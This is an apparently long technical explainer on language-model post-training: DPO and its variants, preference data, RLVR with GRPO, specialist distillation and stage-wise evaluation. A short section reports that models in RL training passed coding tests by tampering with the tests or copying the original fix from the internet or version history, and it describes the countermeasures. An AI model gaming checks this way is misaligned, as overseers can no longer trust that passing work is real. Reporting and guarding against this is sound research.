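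SimPO also normalizes for length but does not use a reference model. It beat DPO and the other methods on every benchmark in the paper that introduced it, *SimPO* (2024), but made the model worse in Lambert and colleagues' test. Differences in hyperparameter settings probably explain much of this disagreement. *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO* (2024) reports a search over many settings in which the best scores of DPO, length-normalized DPO and SimPO were within 0.05 points of one another. The two length-normalized methods did better across the other settings, so their main advantage may be that a developer is less likely to choose a bad setting.

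### Whose answers to compare

DPO doesn't use a reward model, but a person or a model still has to judge which answer is better. For Tülu 3, four models drawn from a large pool answered each prompt, and GPT-4o rated every answer from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and how well it followed instructions. The answer with the highest average rating became the chosen one, and the team picked the rejected one at random from those with lower averages. The choice of judge made little difference in a trial with five judges, where the resulting models' average scores ranged from 56.6 to 57.3.

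Scores rose as the team added prompts, but making 383,000 preference pairs instead of 64,000 from the same prompts brought no overall gain.

The answers in preference pairs can come from the model in training (on-policy data) or from other models. Answers from other models may be better than any the model would write itself. But if the model would almost never write the rejected answer, making that answer even less likely changes little. Lambert and colleagues got better results when some pairs included an answer from their own SFT model than when all the answers came from other models.

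Simplício, Vinagre and colleagues (2026), in *AMALIA Technical Report*, built preference pairs for a European Portuguese model from its own answers. They sampled 32 answers to each prompt from their SFT model, scored them with a public reward model, and paired the best with the worst. This gave the best overall results of the sources they tried, but mathematics and instruction following got worse. They suspect that the reward model favored answers that ignored some of the prompt's constraints. For mathematics, they instead used answers from Qwen3 32B as the chosen ones and answers from the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B as the rejected ones.

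### Fresh pairs during training

Even on-policy pairs go out of date, because the model changes during training while the answers stay the same. Online DPO continually replaces them with new ones. In the version described in *Ministral 3* (2026), a technical report on a family of small models from the French company Mistral, the current model writes two answers to each prompt, and a second model estimates the probability that each is the better one. Training then uses these probabilities instead of labeling one answer the winner and the other the loser. If the second model gives one answer an 80% chance, the loss is lowest when the chat model's implied probability is also 80%. With a simple label, the loss keeps falling as the chat model's implied probability for the winner approaches 100%.

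Sampling during training also exposes the model's current faults. Some of Mistral's models got stuck in endless repetition, and the developers automatically counted any such answer as the loser. A fixed set of other models' answers might not contain this fault. Mistral's team also let the model run tools while it wrote its answers, which improved its tool use.

The team says that online DPO matched human preferences significantly better than SFT alone or ordinary DPO, but it published no figures to support this. Online DPO is also less simple than ordinary DPO, since it again requires sampling answers and using a model to judge them.

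### Delta learning

Ettinger and colleagues improved Olmo 3 Think with pairs of better and poorer answers that no judge had ranked. For all 200,000 prompts, they assumed that Qwen3 32B's answer was better than Qwen3 0.6B's. They did not use Tülu 3's method because it needs a varied pool of models, and few open models showed their reasoning.

This approach comes from *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, in which Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) proposed that a model can learn from the difference between two answers, even if neither is better than what it already writes. They first tested the idea on the number of bold headings in an answer, which is easy to count. A small Llama model averaged 5.9, and they trained it on answers with only two or three.

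| Training | Headings per answer afterward |
|---|---|
| Instruction tuning on answers with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| DPO, 3 headings preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 3 headings preferred to 3 | 6.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings preferred to 3 | 1.1 |

Instruction tuning trained the model toward using three headings. DPO then trained it to prefer more headings, and it ended up turning nearly every word into a heading. This result is good evidence for the hypothesis, but it is also a warning, because nothing in the preference pairs indicated when to stop adding headings.

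In a more realistic test, the researchers trained the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 SFT model to prefer answers from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to those from a 1.5-billion-parameter one. The larger Qwen model was only about as good as the Tülu model, with average scores of 57.5 and 57.2. After DPO, the Tülu model scored 63.4, slightly above the 63.0 it reached with the original Tülu 3 comparisons, whose GPT-4o ratings alone had cost about $10,000. Model size was also a decent substitute for GPT-4o's ratings, matching them on 80.5% of the pairs.

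Next they built 21 datasets from pairs of Qwen2.5 models of different sizes and had GPT-4o rate the answers on a five-point scale. Results improved as the gap in quality widened to about 0.55 points, and changed little after that. Two datasets made the Tülu model worse. In both, the chosen answers came from a 72-billion-parameter model and the rejected ones from models of 32 or 14 billion. Even the rejected answers were probably much better than the Tülu model's own, so training pushed it away from good behavior.

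Geng and colleagues also proved a version of the hypothesis for simple linear classifiers. The difference between a better and a worse teacher points toward the correct classifier, even if both teachers are poor. The teachers' errors also affect the direction of training, but when there are many dimensions, they rarely align with the student's own errors. The student can therefore improve, provided training stops before it learns the teachers' errors too.

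Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) later found much weaker results in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*. They trained a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on the same prompts with different sets of answers. Training on answers from many models, ranked by a judge, raised its average score by 4.80 points. Training on answers from a single pair of models lowered the score by 0.14 points on average across the pairs they tried. Judged data also gave better results for six other models of up to 8 billion parameters.

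They blame differences in style. If the stronger model uses some feature in a share $p_c$ of its answers and the weaker one in a share $p_r$, a guess based on that feature alone picks the chosen answer with probability

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|$$

Suppose the model that writes the chosen answers uses bullet points in 80% of them, and the model that writes the rejected answers uses them in 30%. Always picking the answer with bullet points, and guessing when both or neither have them, identifies the chosen answer 75% of the time, regardless of what the answers say. With a varied pool of models, the same model writes chosen answers in some pairs and rejected ones in others, so its habits are a less reliable clue to which answer was chosen.

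Such clues exist in the data. In one pair of Gemma models, the chosen answer was longer 87% of the time, compared with 55% in the judged data. During training on single pairs, the models also ranked more of the pairs correctly than they did with judged data, yet their benchmark scores hardly improved, as one would expect if they were learning to recognise the writer. The researchers did not test this directly by removing the stylistic clues to see whether the scores recovered. Drawing answers from nine models without a judge improved the average score for three of the four models they trained, though it remained well below the average with judged data.

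The reason the two studies disagree is unclear. Geng and colleagues had also tested a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, and a single Qwen pair did as well on it as the judged data (55.0 against 54.8). The studies used different pairs of models and different benchmarks, and either difference could be the reason. For Olmo 3 Instruct, which doesn't write out its reasoning, Ettinger and colleagues combined both kinds of data and found that each helped.

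### When the chosen answer becomes less likely

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios, which were +2 and −3 in the worked example. Log-ratios of −1 and −6 have the same gap and the same loss of 0.47, but the chosen answer is then only 37% as likely as it was before training. The lost probability has to go to other answers, which may not be in the data.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement. When they trained a small OLMo model on a single prompt to prefer the answer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. The model represents "No" and "Never" similarly, so lowering the probability of "Never" also lowers that of "No". The difference between the two representations may have little to do with the meaning the words share.

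The effect made a model less safe in one experiment. The researchers had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write two answers to each of a set of unsafe requests and trained it with DPO to prefer refusals. Because the model already refused most of these requests, both answers were refusals in more than 70% of the pairs. After training, its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. On-policy data carries this risk because a model's own answers to the same request are often alike. Pairing the best of 32 answers with the worst, as Simplício and colleagues did, should at least make the two more different.

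A developer can detect the problem by tracking the average log-probability of the chosen answers during training. The loss and the share of pairs ranked correctly are not enough, because both can improve while that probability falls. A fall isn't always harmful. In another of Razin and colleagues' experiments, much of the probability lost by "Yes" went to the same word with different capitals or spacing. To tell whether a fall is harmful, the developer also needs to sample some answers and read them.

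Razin and colleagues also found a way to identify risky pairs before training. They add up the model's internal vectors over all the positions in each answer, which gives $H^+$ for the chosen answer and $H^-$ for the rejected one, and compute

$$\langle H^+, H^- \rangle - \|H^+\|^2$$

A high value means the model represents the two answers as similar. When the researchers trained models on groups of pairs with different values, the probability of the chosen answers fell more for the groups with higher values. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict how much the probability fell.

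In the safety test, training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-corrected values prevented the drop in refusals. Adding the ordinary instruction-tuning loss on the chosen answers also prevented the drop, but raised the refusal rate less. Razin and colleagues note that DPO has often worked well for general instruction following, so displacement is probably harmless in many of those cases.

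The two datasets that hurt Geng and colleagues' model fit this pattern. The probabilities of both the chosen and the rejected answers fell during training, and since both were good answers, the ones that became more likely were probably worse.

### DPO or PPO

Rafailov and colleagues compared the two methods on the Reddit summaries that Stiennon and colleagues had used, with GPT-4 as the judge. They then tested the same models on news articles, which neither had been trained on. Lambert and colleagues later compared the methods on Tülu 3's benchmarks.

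| Test | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts, win rate against human-written summaries | 61% | 57% |
| News articles, win rate against human-written summaries | 36% | 26% |
| Early Tülu 3 model, best average score | 57.3 (length-normalized) | 55.5 |
| Later Tülu 3 model, training time | 4 hours on one machine | 28 hours on two machines |

In direct comparisons of the Reddit summaries, people preferred DPO's to PPO's 58% of the time. When the researchers sampled more randomly, PPO's summaries got much worse, while DPO's declined less. The dialogue experiments were a weaker comparison with PPO, because the public PPO model that the researchers tried did no better than its base model. They compared DPO with the best of 128 sampled answers instead, and DPO did about as well.

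Lambert and colleagues compared DPO with PPO on the later Tülu 3 model, using the same prompts for both and training PPO's reward model on the same comparisons that DPO used. PPO scored slightly lower on average and took about 14 times as much machine time. But they trained the reward model only once, without trying to improve it, and they say that more tuning could well have raised PPO's score. These experiments show that DPO gets good results with little machine time on models of up to 8 billion parameters, but not that it beats a carefully tuned PPO run.

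DPO is the easier choice for a fixed set of comparisons and a limited budget, and Meta preferred it for similar reasons when training Llama 3. Online DPO makes sense if a good judge is available and the model has faults that appear only in its own answers. Lambert and colleagues used DPO for Tülu 3's preference tuning but kept PPO for mathematics and following precise instructions, where a program can check every new answer the model writes.

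## Stages added before and after the original two

Tülu 3's training ended with reinforcement learning in which a program checked the answers. Many published recipes now use this kind of training after preference tuning or instead of it. Developers have also added a stage between ordinary pretraining and instruction tuning.

### Midtraining

Ettinger and colleagues built the Olmo 3 base models in three steps. They pretrained the 7-billion-parameter model on 5.9 trillion tokens, then midtrained it on 100 billion tokens selected mainly to improve mathematics, code and question answering. Training on a final 50 billion tokens, including many long documents, extended the text the model can process at once from 8,192 to 65,536 tokens.

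| Olmo 3 7B after | Math | Code | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 23.5 | 19.8 | 68.5 |
| Midtraining | 59.8 | 31.9 | 71.3 |
| Long-document training | 54.4 | 30.6 | 72.5 |

Midtraining used less than 2% as many tokens as pretraining but more than doubled the math score. Much of the new math data was practice material. For each of the 7,500 training problems in MATH, a standard benchmark, the researchers generated 100 similar problems, with solutions in Python and conversations about those solutions. They removed copies of test questions before the final run, so leaked answers are unlikely to explain the improvement, but part of the gain probably comes from practice on the type of question in the benchmarks.

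To choose the data, the team ran many small trials. In a typical trial, they trained on 5 billion tokens from a candidate source mixed with 5 billion tokens of web text, and compared the result with training on web text alone. For mathematics, they tested 25 sources and kept five. They then ran full-length trials of whole mixtures and found that leaving out question-answering and instruction data raised the math score from 57.3 to 60.8 but lowered the question-answering score from 73.1 to 65.9.

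The final mixture also contained instructions and reasoning traces (written-out reasoning that leads to an answer). Removing both from an earlier mixture, while keeping the total number of tokens the same, lowered the math score from 48.7 to 43.1, the code score from 24.4 to 23.3, and the scores on the other groups of tests. Still, the other math data probably accounts for more of the improvement than the instructions and reasoning traces do.

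The team left the chat template for later and separated the messages in the midtraining data with blank lines instead. In a trial with the usual role markers, the model printed the markers in its answers, and its GSM8K score dropped from 49.4 to 0 because the scoring program could no longer find the answers.

Olmo 3 Base is called a base model, but its midtraining data included about 1.45 million examples from the Tülu 3 instruction-tuning collection. The institute that built it had used this kind of data a year earlier to turn a base model into a chat model. The team also tested candidate midtraining mixtures by instruction-tuning the resulting models and evaluating them again, so it chose the base model's data partly for its effect on later stages.

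This makes it hard to say which stage caused a gain. Comparing Olmo 3 Base with its instruction-tuned version understates what instruction data contributes, because the base model was already trained on some. A gain during reinforcement learning may also depend on reasoning traces from midtraining. The fairest test changes one stage and keeps the others the same, as the team did when it removed the instructions and traces.

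By contrast, *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) reports that Microsoft AI used no model-written text in pretraining, tried to remove any it had collected from the web, and kept reasoning traces out of midtraining, which ran to 3.55 trillion tokens. This makes it easier to attribute the model's later tendency to reason at length to reinforcement learning.

### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model's score with a check of the answer. Most current recipes combine it with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that does not use the value model PPO needs.

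Suppose the prompt asks for the sum of all multiples of 7 below 100, which is 735. The model writes eight answers, each with its reasoning followed by a final number. A program extracts each final number and compares it with the stored answer. Microsoft AI uses algebra software for some of these comparisons, so that an equivalent expression such as 7 × 105 also counts. If two answers are correct, those two get a reward of 1 and the other six get 0.

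GRPO then subtracts the group's mean reward, $\bar{R}$, from each reward $R_i$ and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, $s$:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{s}$$

The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58. If only one of the eight had been correct, its advantage would have been +2.65. Rare successes therefore get more weight. The group's average replaces PPO's value model.

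The update applies an answer's advantage to every token in it. In a common version, training maximises

$$\frac{1}{\sum_i |y_i|} \sum_i \sum_t \min\Big(r_{i,t} A_i,\; \text{clip}(r_{i,t},\, 1-\epsilon_{\text{low}},\, 1+\epsilon_{\text{high}})\, A_i\Big)$$

where $|y_i|$ is the number of tokens in answer $i$, and $r_{i,t}$ is a token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer. The clipping works as in PPO, but the two limits can differ. *GLM-5* (2026), a report on a large model from the Chinese company Z.ai, gives a lower limit of 0.2 and an upper one of 0.28, which leaves more room to raise a token's probability than to lower it. Z.ai also dropped the KL penalty to speed up improvement, so this stage needs neither a value model nor a reference model.

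GRPO saves memory but needs many answers per prompt, 32 for GLM-5 and up to 128 for MAI-Thinking-1. It also reinforces all of a correct answer, including any unnecessary steps or even mistakes that later cancel out.

If all the answers to a prompt are correct, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. Microsoft AI therefore samples 16 answers first and continues to 128 only if between 5% and 80% of them are correct. It then trains only on problems with a success rate between 10% and 80% across all 128. Z.ai selected problems that its previous model rarely or never solved but that stronger models, such as GPT-5.2, could solve.

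Training rarely rewards correctness alone. Microsoft AI also subtracts a length penalty, multiplied by the share of the model's answers to that problem that were correct. With its usual setting, an answer half the maximum length loses 0.1 on a problem the model solves 80% of the time, but only about 0.01 on one it solves 10% of the time. This discourages needlessly long answers to easy problems without cutting short the reasoning on hard ones.

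### Checks that a model can cheat

Making good checks takes a lot of work. For mathematics, Microsoft AI rewrote most multiple-choice questions as open questions, because a model could often have earned the reward by guessing. It also looked for errors in the answer keys. When its strongest model rarely reached the stored answer to a problem, a second model compared that answer with the strongest model's most frequent answer, without labels showing which was which. If the second model chose the strongest model's answer, the company dropped the problem.

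For programming, the company started with 4.87 million changes that developers had made to public code in response to reported problems. It tried to turn each into a task with a working copy of the software and a set of tests. Only 265,617 (5.5%) passed every check.

Models still found ways to pass the tests without solving the task. Some looked for the original fix on the internet or in the project's version history, and some tampered with the tests. Microsoft AI restricted internet access, deleted the later history and restored the test files before grading. NVIDIA took similar precautions against models copying the fix when it trained Nemotron 3 Ultra. RLVR avoids the errors of a learned reward model, but models can still exploit the tests, because software can pass them without being good.

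### DeepSeek-R1 and the return of supervised fine-tuning

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek showed that a model could learn to reason at length without instruction tuning. It trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero with GRPO directly from the base model DeepSeek-V3-Base. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated), the only rewards came from fixed rules that checked whether the answer was correct and whether the reasoning was in the required format.

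R1-Zero reasoned well, but *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that its answers were often hard to read and mixed languages, mainly English and Chinese. This was predictable, because a solution with the right final number received the same reward whether it was clear or switched languages halfway through.

DeepSeek therefore put supervised fine-tuning back for the released model, R1, and trained it in four stages.

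| Stage | Training | Data or reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Supervised fine-tuning | Thousands of examples with readable, conversational reasoning |
| 2 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks | Rules for accuracy, format and consistent language |
| 3 | Supervised fine-tuning | About 800,000 examples: the best answers from stage 2, plus other tasks such as writing |
| 4 | Reinforcement learning on all kinds of tasks | Rules, plus reward models for preferences |

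The first stage used a dataset a tiny fraction of the size of Tülu 3's instruction data, and was meant to give the model a readable way of reasoning before reinforcement learning began. The third stage, rejection sampling, which Meta had used for Llama 2-Chat, restored general skills that training on reasoning alone had neglected. Training used preferences only at the end, once the model could reason reliably.

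Microsoft AI ran into the same language problem when it started reinforcement learning without reasoning traces. As the answers grew longer, foreign words appeared in the reasoning and training became unstable. The company fixed this without supervised fine-tuning by adding a reward for staying in English, though it found that excluding very unlikely tokens during sampling worked about as well.

However, the company did use supervised fine-tuning for another purpose. In a step it calls self-distillation, it trained a fresh midtrained model on answers that the earlier model had written during reinforcement learning. About a million reasoning traces were enough for the new model to match the earlier one. This let the team recover from runs that had collapsed, move its progress to a newer base model and switch from a plain-text prompt to a proper chat format. A set that included traces with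 wrong final answers worked about as well as a set of only correct traces.

### Specialists merged into one model

When developers train one model on everything, improving one skill often weakens another. In 2026, several developers responded by training a separate specialist model for each area and then teaching a single model to imitate all of them. Their reports do not show how OpenAI, Anthropic or Google train their current models.

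The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes the method in three steps. Xiaomi first instruction-tuned a general model on millions of examples. It then used reinforcement learning to train specialists in areas such as mathematics, coding, web search and safety. In the last step, called multi-teacher on-policy distillation, it trained the general model as a student, with the specialists as teachers.

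The student writes an answer to a prompt, and the teacher for that subject computes how likely it would have been to write each token at that point. The token's advantage is

$$\hat{A}_t = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

If the student gives a token a probability of 0.2 and the teacher gives it 0.6, the advantage is +1.10, and training makes the token more likely. If the teacher gives it only 0.05, the advantage is −1.39. On average, this reduces the KL divergence of the student from the teacher. Xiaomi can also add the ordinary GRPO advantage, so that correct answers still get an extra reward.

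The method gives the student feedback on every token, as instruction tuning does, but on the student's own answers, as GRPO does. The student therefore also learns how to continue after its own mistakes, which a teacher's answers may never contain. The method needs fewer samples than GRPO because it doesn't compare answers within a group. NVIDIA used one answer per prompt and saw no benefit from more.

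Xiaomi compared the student before and after distillation with the best teacher for each test.

| Test | Student before | Best teacher | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | 77.5 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software) | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 |
| BrowseComp (hard web searches) | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 |
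| Arena-Hard, creative writing | 90.1 | 90.1 | 86.2 |

The student beat its best teacher on eight of twelve tests, though often by less than a point. Xiaomi's claim that the method keeps the best teacher's performance in every area is too strong. On BrowseComp, the student gained only about a third of the available improvement. In creative writing it got worse, even though the best teacher for that test was the student's own earlier version.

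*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a similar recipe with more than ten specialist teachers. DeepSeek trained each one with supervised fine-tuning and then GRPO, and replaced its previous mixed reinforcement learning stage entirely with distillation. Xiaomi's formula compares the student with a teacher only on the token the student wrote, which makes the training signal noisy. DeepSeek compares the two models' probabilities for every token in the vocabulary, which takes more computation but makes training more stable.

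NVIDIA put a general RLVR stage before distillation. As NVIDIA added more kinds of tasks, each kind made up a smaller part of every batch, so the model learned less about it. NVIDIA therefore trained more than ten specialist models and distilled them into one student in two rounds. After the first round, it trained several new teachers from the improved student. For subjects without a specialist, it used an earlier copy of the student as the teacher to limit the loss of existing skills.

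A specialist's skill may come from supervised fine-tuning as well as reinforcement learning. NVIDIA first fine-tuned its science and mathematics teacher on 40 billion tokens, including many solutions written by DeepSeek-V4-Pro. This training and the reinforcement learning that followed raised the teacher's score on a set of olympiad problems from 84.5 to 92.5. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 88.0 at its high reasoning setting. NVIDIA's model may have done better partly because NVIDIA had discarded mathematics solutions with wrong answers. The student's later improvement at mathematics during distillation therefore came partly from imitating another company's model.

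### When distillation works, and whether it is needed

A stronger model is not always a better teacher. In experiments on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, *MOPD* (2026) replaced a mathematics teacher trained from the same starting point as the student with a much larger Qwen3 model. Two of the student's benchmark scores fell, one from 51.5 to 45.6 and the other from 65.3 to 51.6. With another version of the loss, both fell below 1. The larger model's typical answers were too different from the student's for its feedback to be useful.

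NVIDIA had a milder form of this problem with teachers from very different training pipelines. Before distillation, it gave the student a short round of supervised fine-tuning to bring its answers closer to the teachers'. Distillation seems to fail when the student and teacher are too different, unlike DPO, which Razin and colleagues found can fail when two answers are too alike.

The approach spread quickly. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a model with seven specialists, and *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes one with twelve. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes only two, one for reasoning and tool use and one for helpfulness, safety and conversation. The second covers roughly what preference tuning covered in 2022.

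It is less clear that combining the specialists requires on-policy distillation. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) mentions work by another team in which well-tuned training on fixed answers matched on-policy distillation, and combining the models' parameters gave most of the benefit. *Training-Free On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that if the specialists share a base model, a few hundred of their answers are enough to calculate the best match to them exactly for each linear layer, with no further training. In its experiments, the combined model was more accurate on average than either specialist. However, *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) notes that combining parameters has given less reliable gains on large language models, and uses it only to prepare the student for distillation. Distillation works at a large scale, but methods that need less computation may do nearly as well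 when the specialists are closely related.

### Two other recipes

GLM-5's developers trained a single model in stages. After supervised fine-tuning, they used reinforcement learning for reasoning, then for coding and search tasks with tools, and then for general conversation. Each stage risked undoing earlier gains, so they finished with on-policy distillation, using checkpoints from the earlier stages as teachers. This recovers skills the same model had before, whereas Xiaomi's recipe uses distillation to combine skills from different models.

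Microsoft AI trained three specialists: one for science, mathematics and competitive programming, one for software work and tools, and one for helpfulness and safety. It then used ordinary supervised fine-tuning on their answers to combine them into one model. Helpfulness and safety made up 33% of the examples but only 2% of the tokens, because the reasoning traces in the other examples were much longer. This apparently did not harm those skills, and the company found that it should balance the mix by number of examples. A short final round of reinforcement learning improved safety and style and reduced unnecessary refusals. The company kept some science and coding problems in that round because reasoning slowly got worse without them.

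| Model | Stages after base-model training |
|---|---|
| InstructGPT | Supervised fine-tuning, PPO with a reward model |
| Olmo 3 Think | Supervised fine-tuning, DPO, RLVR |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | Supervised fine-tuning, specialists, on-policy distillation |
| DeepSeek-V4 | Specialists, on-policy distillation |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Supervised fine-tuning, RLVR, specialists, short supervised fine-tuning, two rounds of on-policy distillation |
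| GLM-5 | Supervised fine-tuning, three stages of reinforcement learning, on-policy distillation |
| MAI-Thinking-1 | Specialists, supervised fine-tuning on their answers, short reinforcement learning |

Olmo 3 Think is closest to the original sequence and improved at each of its three stages.

### What remains of instruction tuning

All of these recipes still use supervised fine-tuning, but it no longer always comes first, and people write few of the answers. Xiaomi used answers from its own specialist models, and NVIDIA used answers from several other companies' models. Many examples now show a model working through a long task with tools, and some include mistakes that the model later corrects. Z.ai kept these mistakes in the text but masked them in the loss, as developers do with prompts, so that the model learned the corrections without learning to make the mistakes.

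Human-written answers are still used to teach style. Z.ai found that models trained only on model-written answers tend to become wordy and formulaic, so it used answers by skilled writers as examples during its general reinforcement learning stage. This partly reverses the move away from human writing after InstructGPT, though the human answers now serve as examples of style and no longer make up most of the data.

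### What remains of preference tuning

Preferences still matter for tasks without a checkable answer, such as advice or creative writing, but DeepSeek no longer trains a separate reward model that outputs a single score. Instead, the model being trained judges the answers, reasoning about each one using a rubric, a list of things a good answer should do. Reinforcement learning improves both its judging and its answers. DeepSeek says this needs only a small, varied set of human annotations. Xiaomi also uses a language model to grade helpfulness and safety against rubrics.

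NVIDIA kept RLHF for its chat specialist, again with a reward model that reasons before it scores. The company had noticed that larger chat models were better at exploiting a weaker reward model, so it built the reward model from Nemotron 3 Ultra itself. This fits Gao and colleagues' finding that larger reward models suffer less from overoptimization. The reward model can also follow written principles, so NVIDIA can correct a specific fault without collecting new comparisons and retraining the reward model.

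Microsoft AI still trains a reward model only on human preferences. Annotators score several answers side by side from 1 to 5, and the reward is the probability that the model gives an answer the top score. But general preferences turned out to be a poor guide to safety. In an audit, 87.8% of the answers that broke the company's safety policy scored at least 3. An answer therefore gets the lowest possible reward whenever a separate safety judge finds a violation. For some other tasks, the company considers quality only when all the answers in a group do equally well on a more important measure, such as following the user's instructions.

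It also uses a reward for honesty to discourage invented facts. A confident correct answer earns the most, and a hesitant correct answer earns less. Declining to answer is neutral, and a confident wrong answer earns the least. The reward therefore favors declining over inventing an answer, while discouraging hedging on correct answers.

### Training toward a written description

Besides collecting people's preferences between pairs of answers, developers increasingly write down how they want the model to behave and have another model judge whether it does. Anthropic did this for harmlessness in *Constitutional AI* in 2022. Under Microsoft AI's style guide, for example, MAI-Thinking-1 should be warm without flattering the user, avoid emojis unless the conversation is casual, and put important information first.

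Language models grade each answer against the guide, giving 0 for a major fault, 1 for a minor fault and 2 for no fault. The company found that this rough scale worked better than finer grades or rubrics written for each prompt, because it let the judge consider context and was harder for the model being trained to exploit. The company still combines these grades with the human-preference reward model, in part because judges with rubrics tend to make answers longer and more heavily formatted.

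## What each stage added, measured on open models

The Allen Institute for AI released versions of its Tülu 3, OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 models from each stage of post-training, with scores for every version. These scores are among the best public evidence of what each stage adds. Their main gap is the first step, from the base model to the instruction-tuned one.

### How to attribute a gain to a stage

A gain can be attributed to a stage only if nothing else changed between the two measurements, so researchers need to test the models from just before and just after the stage with the same settings. Closed models rarely allow this. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that their developers offer no base version for comparison, so outsiders can't separate the effect of post-training from everything else about the model. The study uses the Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 checkpoints instead.

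Public checkpoints don't always form an unbroken series either. *Coopshift* (2026) compares seven families of models before and after post-training. For one of them, SmolLM2, it uses the base model that the developers published, but the instruction-tuned model's documentation names a version with an 8,000-token context as its parent. The order of the stages can also vary within a family. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes six open models. Three had supervised fine-tuning after reinforcement learning, two had it straight after midtraining, and the smallest didn't have it. Scores "after SFT" therefore include the effect of reinforcement learning for some models in the family but not for others.

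The gain also has to be compared with the noise. Ettinger and colleagues ran 14 models three times on each of their tests and averaged the standard deviations. If two scores each have a standard deviation of $s$, the gap between them has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}\,s$, and chance alone will rarely produce a gap larger than $2\sqrt{2}\,s$.

| Test | Standard deviation of one score | Gap that chance rarely produces |
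|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science questions) | 1.48 | 4.2 |
| AlpacaEval | 1.24 | 3.5 |
| IFEval | 0.88 | 2.5 |
| AIME 2024 | 0.54 | 1.5 |
| MATH | 0.25 | 0.7 |

These figures cover only the randomness in a finished model's answers. Repeating the training adds more variation, as Tülu 3's repeated instruction-tuning runs showed.

A stage can also seem to add a skill when it only helps the model recall test questions it saw in pretraining. To check for this, Ettinger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 Base with random rewards. Its scores did not improve, which is some evidence that memorised questions did not cause the gains from real rewards.

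### From the base model to the instruction-tuned one

This step is the hardest to measure because the base model and the instruction-tuned model need different prompts. An instruction-tuned model can be given a plain question in its chat format, while a base model usually needs solved examples or a carefully worded document. If the base model scores badly, the prompt may be the cause.

*Limite 1B* (Prignano, Cirillo and colleagues, 2026) reports how much the prompt changed the scores of a small model trained only for mathematics. With solved examples in the prompt, the base model scored 80.5% on GSM8K. Adding a marker at the end of the prompt to start written-out reasoning lowered that score to 46.1%, but raised the score on a set of 500 MATH problems from 60.7% to 73.4%. The team suspects that its MATH-style solved examples suited GSM8K poorly. If a later version scored 80% on GSM8K, a researcher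 could credit the training with about 34 points or with nothing, depending on the prompt used for the base model.

The stage-by-stage tables for Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 avoid the problem by starting after instruction tuning. Ettinger and colleagues tested the Olmo 3 base models on a separate suite designed for base models. They gave the post-trained models no solved examples and let them write up to 32,768 tokens. The difference between the 7-billion-parameter base model's mathematics score of 54.4 and the Think model's 94.4 on MATH after instruction tuning therefore doesn't measure what instruction tuning added. When the researchers applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, they first looked for the prompt that gave it the best pass@k before training and removed special formatting from the test questions. This makes it less likely that the measured gain comes from overcoming a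 bad prompt.

*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gave every version of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 the same test of recalling information from its prompt. The base model failed 194 times out of 400, the SFT model 58 times, the DPO model 49 times and the final model 48 times. Nearly all of the improvement came with instruction tuning (SFT). However, even an identical test may put a base model at a disadvantage if it suits tuned models, and according to the study, comparing stages does not isolate the effect of the training objective.

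OpenAI made the best-known comparison of this kind when it released GPT-4 in March 2023. It tested the base model and the final model, after RLHF, on the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams, with solved examples in the prompt. The base model averaged 73.7% and the final model 74.0%, and OpenAI concluded that post-training had not changed the model's abilities much. It did not compare them on written answers, because better instruction following would probably have helped the final model there.

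That conclusion does not hold for current post-training on mathematics, though it was reasonable for multiple-choice exams in 2023. Limite's base model scored 3.3% on AIME 2026 without the reasoning marker, and the final model scored 94.0%. Prignano and colleagues trained the base model on millions of filtered solutions, then alternated further supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. The 90-point gap is too large for the prompt to explain, although the test conditions account for part of it. The base model could write only 8,192 tokens, and adding the marker alone raised its AIME 2024 score from 3.3% to 15.5%.

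### Tülu 3 and OLMo 2

Lambert and colleagues reported scores for three versions of each Tülu 3 model. These are the results for the smallest, with 8 billion parameters.

| Tülu 3 8B (2024) | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 12 tests | 60.6 | 64.7 | 65.1 |
| AlpacaEval | 12.4 | 33.5 | 34.5 |
| MATH | 31.5 | 42.0 | 43.7 |
| GSM8K | 76.2 | 84.3 | 87.6 |
| IFEval | 72.8 | 81.1 | 82.4 |
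| TruthfulQA | 46.8 | 56.1 | 55.0 |
| HumanEval (programming, pass@10) | 86.2 | 83.9 | 83.9 |
| Safety | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 |

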